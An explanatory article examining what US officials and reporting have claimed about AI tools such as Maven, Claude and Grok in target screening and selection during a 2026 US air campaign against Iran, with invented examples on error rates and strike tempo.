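Israel's campaign in Lebanon is the strongest evidence against calling the first day in Iran unprecedented. In September 2024 Israel said it had hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours. That is about 60 per cent more than US forces hit on 28 February 2026, and about as many as American and Israeli forces hit together that day. Airwars points out that Lebanon borders Israel, which makes the flying much simpler, and Israel's pace there soon fell to 280 targets a day. But the American pace in Iran fell about as sharply, to about 250 targets on the second day. Even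 if Israel hit only 280 targets on each of the three days after its opening attack, its four-day total would have been over 2,400, more than US forces hit in Iran in the same time.

Cooper's wording was narrower than many of the headlines. He called the strikes "into Iran" unprecedented, which is accurate by number of targets. Israel hit 900 targets there in the entire June 2025 war, and US forces alone hit more than that in a day.

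## What have Hawkins, Cooper and other officials said about AI?

Centcom's officers have described AI as tools that sort incoming data to help people decide faster. Cameron Stanley, a Pentagon official outside Centcom, later made a much stronger claim. Stanley, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, whose office provides the software, told Congress in May 2026 that AI had "enabled" US forces to hit thousands of targets. He repeated the claim a month later in a lawsuit about a power plant.

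### Hawkins's interview with Bloomberg

Hawkins, Centcom's spokesman, discussed AI in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), published on 5 March, the sixth day of the campaign. Manson's *War Games* (2026) reprints the full story.

Hawkins's main claim was that AI supports the initial screening of incoming data, which frees human analysts for higher-level analysis and verification. So analysts check what the software passes on to them, but Hawkins did not say whether anyone also checks the items it filters out, which those analysts would not see.

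He also said that AI narrows down what analysts need to focus on by generating "points of interest". Staff would still have to put a point of interest through the Joint Chiefs' checks before it became a target. Hawkins did not say how many points of interest the software generated, or how many became targets.

The third use he described was retrieving and organising data from Centcom's systems, which is closer to search than to target selection.

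Hawkins also said the tools "do not replace" the humans in charge "or make targeting decisions". He said they assist experts in "a rigorous process aligned with US policy, military doctrine and the law", and that commanders and other leaders take part in selecting targets. These statements describe the procedure around the software and don't address how well it works.

Hawkins denied that AI makes the decisions, but not that it suggests targets. Everything he told Bloomberg would be true if software had suggested every target and an officer had approved each one, and also if the software had only sorted photographs. The first case would require far more trust in the software.

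Cooper did not credit AI with any number of targets either. Bloomberg's story opens with the 2,000 targets and his comparison with 2003, and his remarks on AI follow directly, so a reader could easily take AI as the explanation for the scale of the strikes. Hawkins claimed only that the tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster".

He declined to name the tools or the companies that make them. Secrecy is the obvious reason, but naming them would also have been awkward. The week before, Hegseth had declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk and given military contractors six months to stop working with it, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using it. Yet people familiar with the operation told Manson anonymously that the military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, against Iran.

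### Cooper on speed and human control

Cooper made his first detailed claim about speed in a video on 11 March, by which time US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said that AI systems sift vast amounts of data in seconds and can reduce to seconds processes that once took "hours and sometimes even days".

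Cooper did not say which processes he meant. Cutting a day's work to 30 seconds would make it nearly 3,000 times faster, but the campaign as a whole did not speed up nearly that much. An air tasking order alone normally takes days to prepare. He was probably talking about single steps, such as searching many reports for everything about one site. Reducing such a step to seconds may save a lot of time overall or hardly any, depending on what the staff have to wait for next.

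Like Hawkins, Cooper said that humans would stay in control and "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when. This assurance covers only "final" decisions, so software could still make earlier ones, such as which of several hundred sites an officer sees first.

Cooper did not name any systems. Centcom's published fact sheets list the aircraft, ships and weapons in the operation but not Maven, as the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* noted. The fact sheets include a note about "special capabilities we can't list here!"

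He returned to the subject at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, during a ceasefire and just after a trip to the region. According to the Department of War transcript, he said he had met teams who used AI "every single day" to sift information and help commanders decide faster, and added that "humans are always in the loop in this process". This is a weaker assurance than the one in March, because "in the loop" can describe a person who approves each strike but also, on a generous reading, a person who supervises a system and can interrupt it. No reporter asked him to explain. The only question that mentioned AI was about a fake video of Jesus that Iranian embassy accounts were sharing.

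Other commanders have made a similar distinction between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) and AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*.

Civilian leaders were less precise. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early April Trump told Time magazine, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," referring to lethal decisions, which he said were for a president to make. No president can personally approve a thousand targets in a day, so his answer is little help in understanding how officers handled individual strikes in Iran.

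Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April that AI gives the military an advantage in many areas, including "targeting cycles". At the same hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, complained that she had not yet heard Hegseth promise to keep AI from making final targeting decisions. Cooper had made that promise in a video seven weeks earlier, but he was speaking for one command, while Hegseth sets policy for the whole department.

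### Stanley's testimony to Congress

Stanley made a much larger claim in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House armed services subcommittee for a hearing on 14 May. He wrote that Maven and the War Data Platform (a department-wide store of military data) had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks.

That is Centcom's total for the entire campaign up to 6 April. Stanley was therefore crediting the software with a role in every target, including the hundreds that planners had prepared before the war. This may be fair if he meant only that the staff kept all their targeting data in Maven, though tanker aircraft also enabled most of the air strikes in that sense. If he meant that US forces could not have hit those targets without the software, he was making a much stronger claim, and he offered no evidence for it.

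Stanley also made Cooper's claim about speed stronger. Cooper had said that AI can reduce some processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. Stanley wrote that the two systems had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". He left out the hours, "can" and "sometimes", and he applied the claim to targeting, although Cooper had not named the processes.

Further down, Stanley said the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Centcom's area had fallen from weeks to hours. This figure and the drop to seconds can both be right only if they measure different things. Synchronising presumably means fitting many units' targets, aircraft and weapons into one plan, while the drop to seconds may refer to one step for one target. He defined neither term, and he did not say when the slower times were recorded or on what kind of operation.

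His other numbers describe how much people used the software. The number of users had quadrupled, and daily consumption of AI data had risen eightfold. Maven had more than 50,000 users, and hundreds of them could work on the same material at once. His teams had added new sources of intercepted signals and had met Centcom's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. These figures suggest that staff found the software useful, or at least had to use it. But usage would rise in any large war, and it does not measure accuracy or time saved.

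"The question now is not whether it works," Stanley wrote, but how to extend it to more than three million people across the department. He was addressing a committee with a say over his office's budget, and he told its members in his conclusion that the investments required "will be significant".

A month earlier, DefenseScoop (2026) had reported on a demonstration in which he introduced Maven as a Palantir product "that we are deploying across the entire department". The system's existence was no secret, so Hawkins and Cooper must have had another reason for not mentioning it, such as a general policy of not discussing the tools used in a current operation.

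Cooper, who ran the campaign, testified to the Senate on the same day as Stanley's hearing. In his opening statement, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026), he called the campaign's results "the culmination of months of careful planning, built upon decades of experience", and said that every success "starts and ends with our people". He did not mention AI in the statement, but it was short and covered several operations, so the omission does not prove that he thought AI unimportant. Still, he explained the campaign quite differently from Stanley, the official who supplied its software.

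### A declaration about a power plant

Stanley's next statement was about Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and arose from a pollution lawsuit. On 14 April the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI and MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act. It alleged that they had installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the necessary permits, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The turbines power data centres that run Grok. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that the turbines did not need permits.

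The NAACP asked for penalties of $124,426 a day and an order to shut the turbines down until xAI obtained permits. On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asking the court to let the government join the case and to dismiss it. It attached a sworn declaration from Stanley.

The best-known claim in the filing appears in two versions. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote in their brief that Grok, working "through" Maven, had enabled the military to use more than 2,000 munitions against "2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours. But Stanley wrote, in a sentence The Debrief (2026) printed in full, that "MSS frontier workflows" had enabled the strikes. MSS is the Maven Smart System, and a frontier workflow is presumably a task in Maven that uses one of the most advanced AI models.

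Stanley began that sentence by presenting the strikes as an example of how the department uses the Grok Gov Model, the government version of Grok, and ended it by calling them a testament to the "operational efficiency" that the model had made possible. So he credited Maven's AI workflows with enabling the strikes and Grok with making those workflows efficient, which the lawyers shortened to a claim about Grok.

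Neither version supports the claim that Grok did the work alone. L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* interpreted the sentence as being about Maven, and noted that Maven initially ran on Claude. Stanley's sentence implies but does not state that Grok was already working inside Maven during the first four days. As C4ISRNET noted, he did not explain how operators used it. The Debrief wrote that Grok had fired the missiles, which Stanley's sentence does not support.

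The figures are almost certainly Cooper's count from 3 March, slightly tidied, so they do not confirm it independently. But if Stanley chose the word "distinct" carefully, it adds one detail, that Centcom's early total counted each target only once, even when aircraft went back to hit it again.

Stanley also swore that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the department's top-secret network. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models work with, and he put the total at roughly 1.5 billion words. If all of the 50,000 users he had mentioned in May worked on that network, they would average about 30,000 words each a day. Stanley gave the total as a current rate in June, and it covers the whole department's use of Maven on that network, for recruitment and readiness as well as targeting. We therefore can't use it to work out how much text the models processed for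 Centcom in the first days of March.

Stanley wrote the declaration to protect xAI's electricity supply, so he had a reason to make Grok look indispensable. He argued that without the plant, xAI would lose capacity to train and improve future versions of Grok, which would harm the military. He also stated that Grok has features "found in no other frontier AI model". But by his own count, three other proprietary models could support national security work, and two other providers could serve the secret and top-secret networks.

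A sworn declaration usually deserves more weight than an interview, because people who lie in one risk prosecution. Stanley's deserves only a little more, because "enabled" is so vague that it would be hard to prove false. The U.S. Department of Justice also argued that the court had no role in reviewing the government's reasons for wanting the case dismissed. If the judge accepted that, the court would not need to test what Stanley said about Iran.

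Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the NAACP, said in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI*, "This isn't about national security." She called the motion an attempt to protect wealthy technology companies from pollution laws. She objected to using the strikes as an argument for the turbines but did not dispute Stanley's account of the strikes.

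### How the claim grew

| Date (2026) | Speaker and setting | What AI did | Systems named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Hawkins, interview | Assisted experts by screening and organising data | None |
| 11 March | Cooper, video | Sifted data in seconds and could shorten some processes from hours or days | None |
| 16 April | Cooper, Pentagon briefing | Sifted information and helped commanders decide faster | None |
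| 14 May | Stanley, House testimony | Enabled strikes on upwards of 13,000 targets | Maven, War Data Platform |
| 15 June | Stanley, sworn declaration | Enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Maven, Grok |

The claim grew more because Stanley began making it than because officials learned anything new during the campaign. Cooper's remarks in April were no stronger than those in March, and neither he nor Hawkins attributed a specific number of targets to AI. Stanley did so twice, each time using Centcom's full total for the period.

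The three men also spoke for different purposes. Hawkins and Cooper were speaking during a public argument about whether machines were choosing whom to kill, and they accompanied each claim about AI with an assurance about humans. Stanley was defending software to the lawmakers who fund it, and later a supplier in court. His testimony to the House describes tools that "amplify human judgment" but doesn't promise that a person makes the final decision. All three could be describing the same system accurately, because "assist" and "enable" are both vague enough to fit it.

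Maven's use in the operation is now fairly well established, because Stanley testified to it. Hawkins and Cooper had not named any system. Congress could check Stanley's figures for users and tokens by asking for the system logs. The military could also produce records of who approved each strike, which would test, at least on paper, the assurances that humans make the decisions. The claims about time saved are harder to check, because nobody has said what was timed or what it was compared with.

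Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett wrote in an analysis for the Lieber Institute at West Point, quoted by The Debrief, that Centcom claimed to be generating 1,000 targets per hour. Hawkins, Cooper and Stanley did not give that number in any of the statements in the table. It may be a garbled version of the 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours, although a system could in principle generate far more candidate targets than a force could strike.

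None of the three officials gave an error rate for the software, the share of struck targets that AI had proposed, or the time a person spent reviewing each one, so their statements are compatible with almost any view of AI's role. If AI had proposed all 2,000 of the early targets and been wrong about one in ten, human reviewers would have had 200 mistakes to catch in four days. If it had proposed only 100 and been wrong about one in a hundred, they would have had one mistake to catch.

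## How does AI screen the data behind a strike?

Image-recognition software searches satellite pictures and drone video for objects such as vehicles and missile launchers, and marks the ones it finds. The Maven Smart System puts these marks on a map with other intelligence about the same places, and analysts accept or reject each mark. Language models such as Claude mostly work with text, searching and summarising reports and drafting plans. Hawkins's "initial screening" probably refers to some mixture of these tasks. Public documents describe how Maven works in general, but not how Centcom set it up for Iran.

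CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes "Maven" as a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and includes several AI projects, and the Maven Smart System as the Palantir platform where people use the results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military, took over the image recognition in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. A claim that Maven found a target may therefore refer to NGA's image models, Palantir's platform or both.

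### From the sensor to the analyst's screen

The platform first collects data from sources including drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Centcom's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Bloomberg Law's figure of more than 150 comes from earlier public statements by military officials, so it is compatible with Manson's.

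Many of these systems have their own data formats and do not connect easily with each other. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Analysts also have far more imagery than they can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a day. The military collects much more than Maxar does.

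The next step is image recognition, also called computer vision. Developers train a model on pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. For each object it recognises in a new picture, the model typically gives a position, a label such as "truck", and a confidence score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the platform draws a yellow box around the object on the user's screen. The threshold therefore screens the data by determining which objects analysts see.

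A box shows only that something at a certain point looks like, say, a launcher, so the platform combines it with other reports about the same place. According to Defense One, Maven compares public information, which might include social media posts about troop movements, with closed sources such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. A radar signal and an intercepted call from the same spot as the box would strengthen the case for a launcher.

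The platform can combine only the reports it can access. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at a site in the Iranian city of Minab that the US had classified as a naval facility. The site had become a primary school, which an American missile hit on the first day of the campaign. The analyst's note was in a system that was not connected to the others, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder.

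Commanders can also use Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A separate algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could attack a chosen target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Public accounts don't explain how the software measures importance, which would have to depend on the commander's aims.

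Finally, people decide what to do with the results. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In that version, Maven highlighted images for intelligence analysts to review. It then sent a proposed target to the officers who could approve it, to the unit that would fire, and back to analysts to assess the damage. In the Pentagon's more recent public demonstrations, a user can select a detected object, choose a weapon, order the strike and watch the result on one screen.

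Accepting a box and approving an attack are separate decisions, even if both happen on the same screen. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* similarly says that no single algorithm turns raw data into an approved target. Different tools handle object recognition, weapon matching, estimates of civilian harm and damage assessment, and some are more automated than others.

The claim that Centcom generates 1,000 targets an hour may have come from an Army goal that Probasco's study also describes. In 2024, Army leaders hoped Maven would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them.

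Image recognition probably mattered less on the first day in Iran than later. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the military's AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on Centcom's target list. It would therefore be most useful for finding mobile launchers during the campaign. But Palantir's documentation lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities, so the software also has a part in preparing planned attacks.

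Centcom had used image recognition in combat before Operation Epic Fury. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said computer vision had helped identify them. According to Airwars, the US military had not publicly said this about individual strikes before.

### An invented example

Centcom has not published figures on how well its screening works, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that sensors over a country pick up 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are real military targets. An image-recognition model flags 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It therefore flags 900 real targets and 1,980 harmless objects, or 2,880 in total.

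If an analyst needs one minute per item, 24 analysts working without a break would take almost three days to look at all 100,000 objects, but only two hours to check the 2,880 flagged items.

But only 31 per cent of the flagged items are real targets, so a force that attacked everything on the list would hit more than two harmless objects for every real target. Although the model classifies about 98 per cent of all objects correctly, there are 99 harmless objects for every real target, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

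Verification therefore has to be very good. If the analysts caught 95 per cent of the wrongly flagged objects and never rejected a real target, they would still approve 99 harmless objects along with the 900 real targets. About one in ten items on their final list would be wrong.

The model also misses 100 real targets. Analysts cannot find them by checking the flagged items, because they are among the 97,120 objects the model did not flag. Analysts who checked 1,000 of those objects at random would expect to find about one target.

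Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The table shows the same 100,000 objects at three settings.

| Setting | Real targets flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Items to check | Share that are real | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (flags 70% of real targets, 0.5% of the rest) | 700 | 495 | 1,195 | 59% | 300 |
| Medium (90% and 2%) | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 | 31% | 100 |
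| Loose (98% and 10%) | 980 | 9,900 | 10,880 | 9% | 20 |

The best setting depends on the consequences of its errors. A commander who fears a missile attack may want the loose setting, because missing a launcher could get people killed. But that setting gives analysts almost four times as much to check as the medium one, so they will be tempted to hurry.

Joining data can greatly improve the list. Suppose intercepted signals support 80 per cent of the real targets on the medium list and, by chance, 5 per cent of the harmless objects. Then 720 real targets and 99 harmless objects would have both kinds of evidence, so 88 per cent of those items would be real. This works only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same outdated record, the second would repeat the first's error.

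The list would also become less accurate as a campaign succeeded. If the force destroyed 900 of the 1,000 real targets, the same model would flag about 90 of the remaining 100 and still flag 1,980 harmless objects. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged objects would then be real targets.

### Published accuracy figures

The few public figures for Maven's image recognition are old. Maven's team deployed its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to search video from small reconnaissance drones. After a week of combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

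Figures from 2024 were lower, but for a different task. Soldiers using various kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60 per cent, or 30 per cent in snow. Bloomberg reported these figures, and the Kyiv Independent and the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) repeated them. At 60 per cent, the model in the invented example would miss 400 real targets instead of 100.

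The image models have probably improved since then. NGA says Maven has improved their accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". Its page gives no figures, test conditions or date, so it is unclear whether the claim would hold for tanks in snow.

Developers can also adjust a model quickly. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The exercises ran on a 90-day cycle of development and testing, so a result from 2024 could be many versions out of date by March 2026. The weather problem also shows that accuracy measured in one place may not carry over to another, and nobody has published a test on Iranian terrain.

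None of these sources reports how often the model wrongly flags something as a target. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of the items on an analyst's list were real targets, because that share depends at least as much on the rate of false flags as on how many real targets the model finds.

Even a perfect image-recognition model could identify only what a picture shows, such as a building with a wall around it. The building's use may not be visible from above, so analysts also need other sources, many of them written.

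### What a language model adds

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the software that connects language models to Maven. Palantir documents seen by CSIS describe several tools that use the platform. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and carry out tasks with them. Another tool provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and a third lets people without programming skills build small functions. The documents also describe a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is a notoriously slow process.

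A Pentagon spokesperson similarly said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that Maven can sift through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. For example, an officer might ask which sites near an airfield had appeared in reports about missiles during the past month. The model could find and summarise the reports, then draft a plan for watching the sites.

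Language models are trained mainly on text, such as books, websites and computer code, which makes them useful for many general tasks. Image-recognition models do a narrower job and often learn it from specialised military pictures. They record what kind of object was at a given place and time, and a language model can work with thousands of these records. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns in these detections over time. For example, once other software has recognised the trucks at a depot, a language model might find that the same ones leave every third night.

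Palantir demonstrated this division of work in March 2026. In one example, an outside AI system detected the objects, Maven imported the detections, and users then asked an AI agent questions about them. The division may not last, because many newer language models can also process images and NGA wants to use generative AI to discover new types of object. But in public accounts of Maven, separate models still recognize the objects.

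The two technologies also make different mistakes. An image model may label a water tank as a launcher, an error an analyst can often catch by looking at the picture. A language model may write a convincing summary that misstates the reports. To catch that, the analyst has to read the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Defense One describes Claude as an add-on to Maven rather than a necessary part of it, disputing the impression in some early coverage that a chatbot was choosing what to bomb. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and Palantir's platform offered other AI models before Claude reached the military's classified networks. The article also cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude helps coordinate the other models and tools but does not directly recommend targets. On this account,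 Claude is a sophisticated interface that simplifies the operator's work.

Others give Claude a larger role. A scholar and former naval intelligence officer wrote in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that Maven's algorithms identify potential targets, while Claude helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. According to Klare, the ability to generate and rank target lists began with the addition of Claude.

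Defense One argues persuasively that Maven could work without Claude, but Claude may still have contributed substantially in March 2026. Usage figures suggest that staff relied heavily on language models. The Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that daily use of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens at one point during the campaign, and that the daily peak had risen by 4,425 per cent. If both figures describe the same peak, the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens. Overall use of Maven rose much less, by 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones, so people were probably giving the models much longer documents or leaving more work to automated agents. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users across the military also grew, and had passed 100,000 by September. The Pentagon declined to give specific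 examples of what this activity produced.

### What anonymous sources said

Two people told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets during the planning of the attack, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. This is the most specific claim about AI's part in target selection. Responsible Statecraft and The Decoder also reported it, but both relied on the Post, so their articles are not independent evidence.

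More people support the claim that the military used the system than the claim about suggested targets, which has two sources. Five people told the Post that American and Israeli forces were both using Maven and that Claude partly powered the American version, according to a story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Those five may include the two sources for the suggested targets.

An unstated number of anonymous people familiar with the operations told Bloomberg Law that Claude was working well and had become central to US operations against Iran. "Central" could mean that Claude helped to choose targets, or that staff used it all day to search their files. The Wall Street Journal was more specific, listing intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quoted that list and pointed out how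 deeply the model was built into the Pentagon's systems.

Named officials have confirmed less than anonymous sources have claimed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News that the department used Claude to synthesise documents and improve logistics and supply chains. He was describing the department as a whole and did not mention targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Stanley discussed replacing the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations. The evidence that the campaign used Anthropic's technology therefore no longer comes only from anonymous sources, although the claim about hundreds of suggested targets still does.

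The word "suggested" is also ambiguous. The software may have selected and ranked entries from Centcom's existing database of thousands of possible targets, which would be much less remarkable than discovering hundreds of sites that no analyst had noticed. The Post's sources did not say how many of the suggestions were new, how many were rejected by officers, or how many were eventually hit by US forces.

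The claim grew in later retellings. The Decoder wrote in its article on the Minab school that the system had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This seems to conflate the hundreds of targets suggested during planning with the 1,000 that US forces hit in the first 24 hours.

The reporting also makes it unlikely that Grok played a significant part in the first four days, as Stanley's sworn declaration in June implied. In March he told Bloomberg it would take more than a month even to start moving away from Anthropic's products. Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and CSIS found that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models up to that point. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described Claude as one of several language models on the system, so Grok may have been available in some form. But officials would have had much less trouble replacing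 Claude if Maven's users had already been working with Grok during the first strikes.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Pentagon demanded new terms allowing "any lawful use", Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

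Claude's replacement in Maven provides some evidence of how much the system depended on it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, and found Grok faster than either. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a month later Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact. He said users could now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with freely available weights. Both men had reasons to play down the disruption, since Michael was defending the Pentagon's decision and Sankar's company sells the platform.

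If they are right, Claude was replaceable, as Defense One had argued in the spring. But the Pentagon replaced it with other language models, so the change shows little about how much Maven's users depended on language models in general.

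## Did AI make the pace possible?

AI probably did not make the first day's pace possible, though it may have reduced the staff and time needed. Centcom had months to prepare for 28 February 2026, and the US-led coalition in Iraq attacked roughly as many aim points on the main opening day in 2003 without modern AI. AI could have mattered more in the following weeks, when US forces needed a steady supply of new targets. How much it mattered then depends on how many targets Centcom had ready before the war, and Centcom has not published that number.

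Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, is also cautious about crediting AI for the pace of the first day. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours "doesn't have to be because of AI", but added that Centcom's commander and spokesman had both taken the time to say they were using it.

### What limits a force's tempo

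A force can hit only as many targets in a day as its scarcest resource allows. The most important resources are approved targets, staff to plan the attacks, aircraft and launchers, and munitions. Suppose a headquarters has 3,000 approved targets, finished plans for 1,500 of them, enough aircraft and launchers to attack 1,000, and munitions for 1,200. It can hit only 1,000, even if software doubles the speed of planning. Doubling the aircraft and launchers would raise the total to 1,200, the most its munitions allow.

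AI mostly affects the supply of approved targets and the work of planning. It can't move a carrier within range of Iran or add missiles to a ship, but it may help aircraft indirectly. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This claim is more specific than Cooper's about hours and seconds because Conley named the process and gave both times, but it concerns the safety of aircrews, not the choice of targets.

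The timing of the staff's work also matters. Even a slow staff can build a large stock of approved targets if it has months before a war, but the number of new targets the force approves each day during the war depends on how fast the staff works.

In an invented example, a force starts a war with 3,000 approved targets and finished plans for attacking 1,000 of them. Its aircraft can attack at most 1,000 targets a day. After the first day, its staff can plan 300 attacks and approve 200 new targets a day. The force hits 1,000 targets on the first day and has 2,000 left. It then hits 300 a day, so the list shrinks by 100 a day and runs out after 20 more days. After that, the force can hit only the 200 new targets it approves each day. The second row of the table shows the result if software doubles the speed of both planning and approval.

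| | First day | Until the list runs out | Afterwards | Total in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 1,000 | 300 a day for 20 days | 200 a day | 8,800 |
| With the software | 1,000 | 600 a day for 10 days | 400 a day | 14,600 |

The software adds 5,800 targets over the month but none on the first day. It could have raised the first day's total only if the staff had had too little time to prepare.

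### How Centcom prepared for the first day

Centcom seems to have had enough time to plan. Caine spoke of months and sometimes years of planning against these targets, and CSIS says US forces worked from Centcom's long-standing target list on the first day. At least one entry was older than Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, analysts had added the compound in Minab, where an American missile hit a school, to the database well over ten years before the strike.

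The military took about a month to assemble the aircraft, ships and weapons. In the 30 days before the attack, it moved in thousands of service members, hundreds of fighters, dozens of refuelling tankers and two carrier strike groups, along with munitions and fuel, Caine said in the Department of War transcript. The carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had to cross the Atlantic. The Vermont Air National Guard's F-35s, which had been taking part in the American operation in Venezuela, went on to the Middle East instead of going home.

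B-2s flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States, so none could make a second trip in the first 24 hours, no matter how many targets the staff had ready.

No software could have replaced this build-up. Caine did not mention AI in his prepared remarks on 2 March. That is only weak evidence about AI's importance, because the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic, which gave him good reason to avoid the subject.

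The pre-war list does not rule out a role for AI, however, because Centcom was already using Maven while it prepared for the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of new locations were added to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. Two of the Washington Post's anonymous sources said that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets during planning. If these were the same locations, AI helped to enlarge the list shortly before the war.

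But "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. Even if US forces hit all those targets on the first day, AI could have supplied between a fifth and nine-tenths of that day's total. If the software only ranked targets that analysts had already listed, it supplied none. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, which suggests a more modest role for AI.

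### Arguing from the pace to the AI

The Washington Post reported that the military had used its most advanced AI yet "in order to" strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, in an article reprinted by The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). But the three people the Post cited there described real-time targeting and prioritisation, which would help more with new targets than with a list that already existed. One of the Post's sources also said the two systems were turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

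Several outside analysts have inferred AI's role from the number of targets. RUSI called the first day's tempo "unachievable by humans alone" and said that AI had "seemingly enabled" the rate of the American and Israeli strikes. Jones, a lecturer in war and conflict at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that carrying out the strikes in that way would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Airwars thought the American rates suggested that AI was feeding the target lists. A report summarised by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) drew the same conclusion about Maven from the tempo, although the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on the system's performance.

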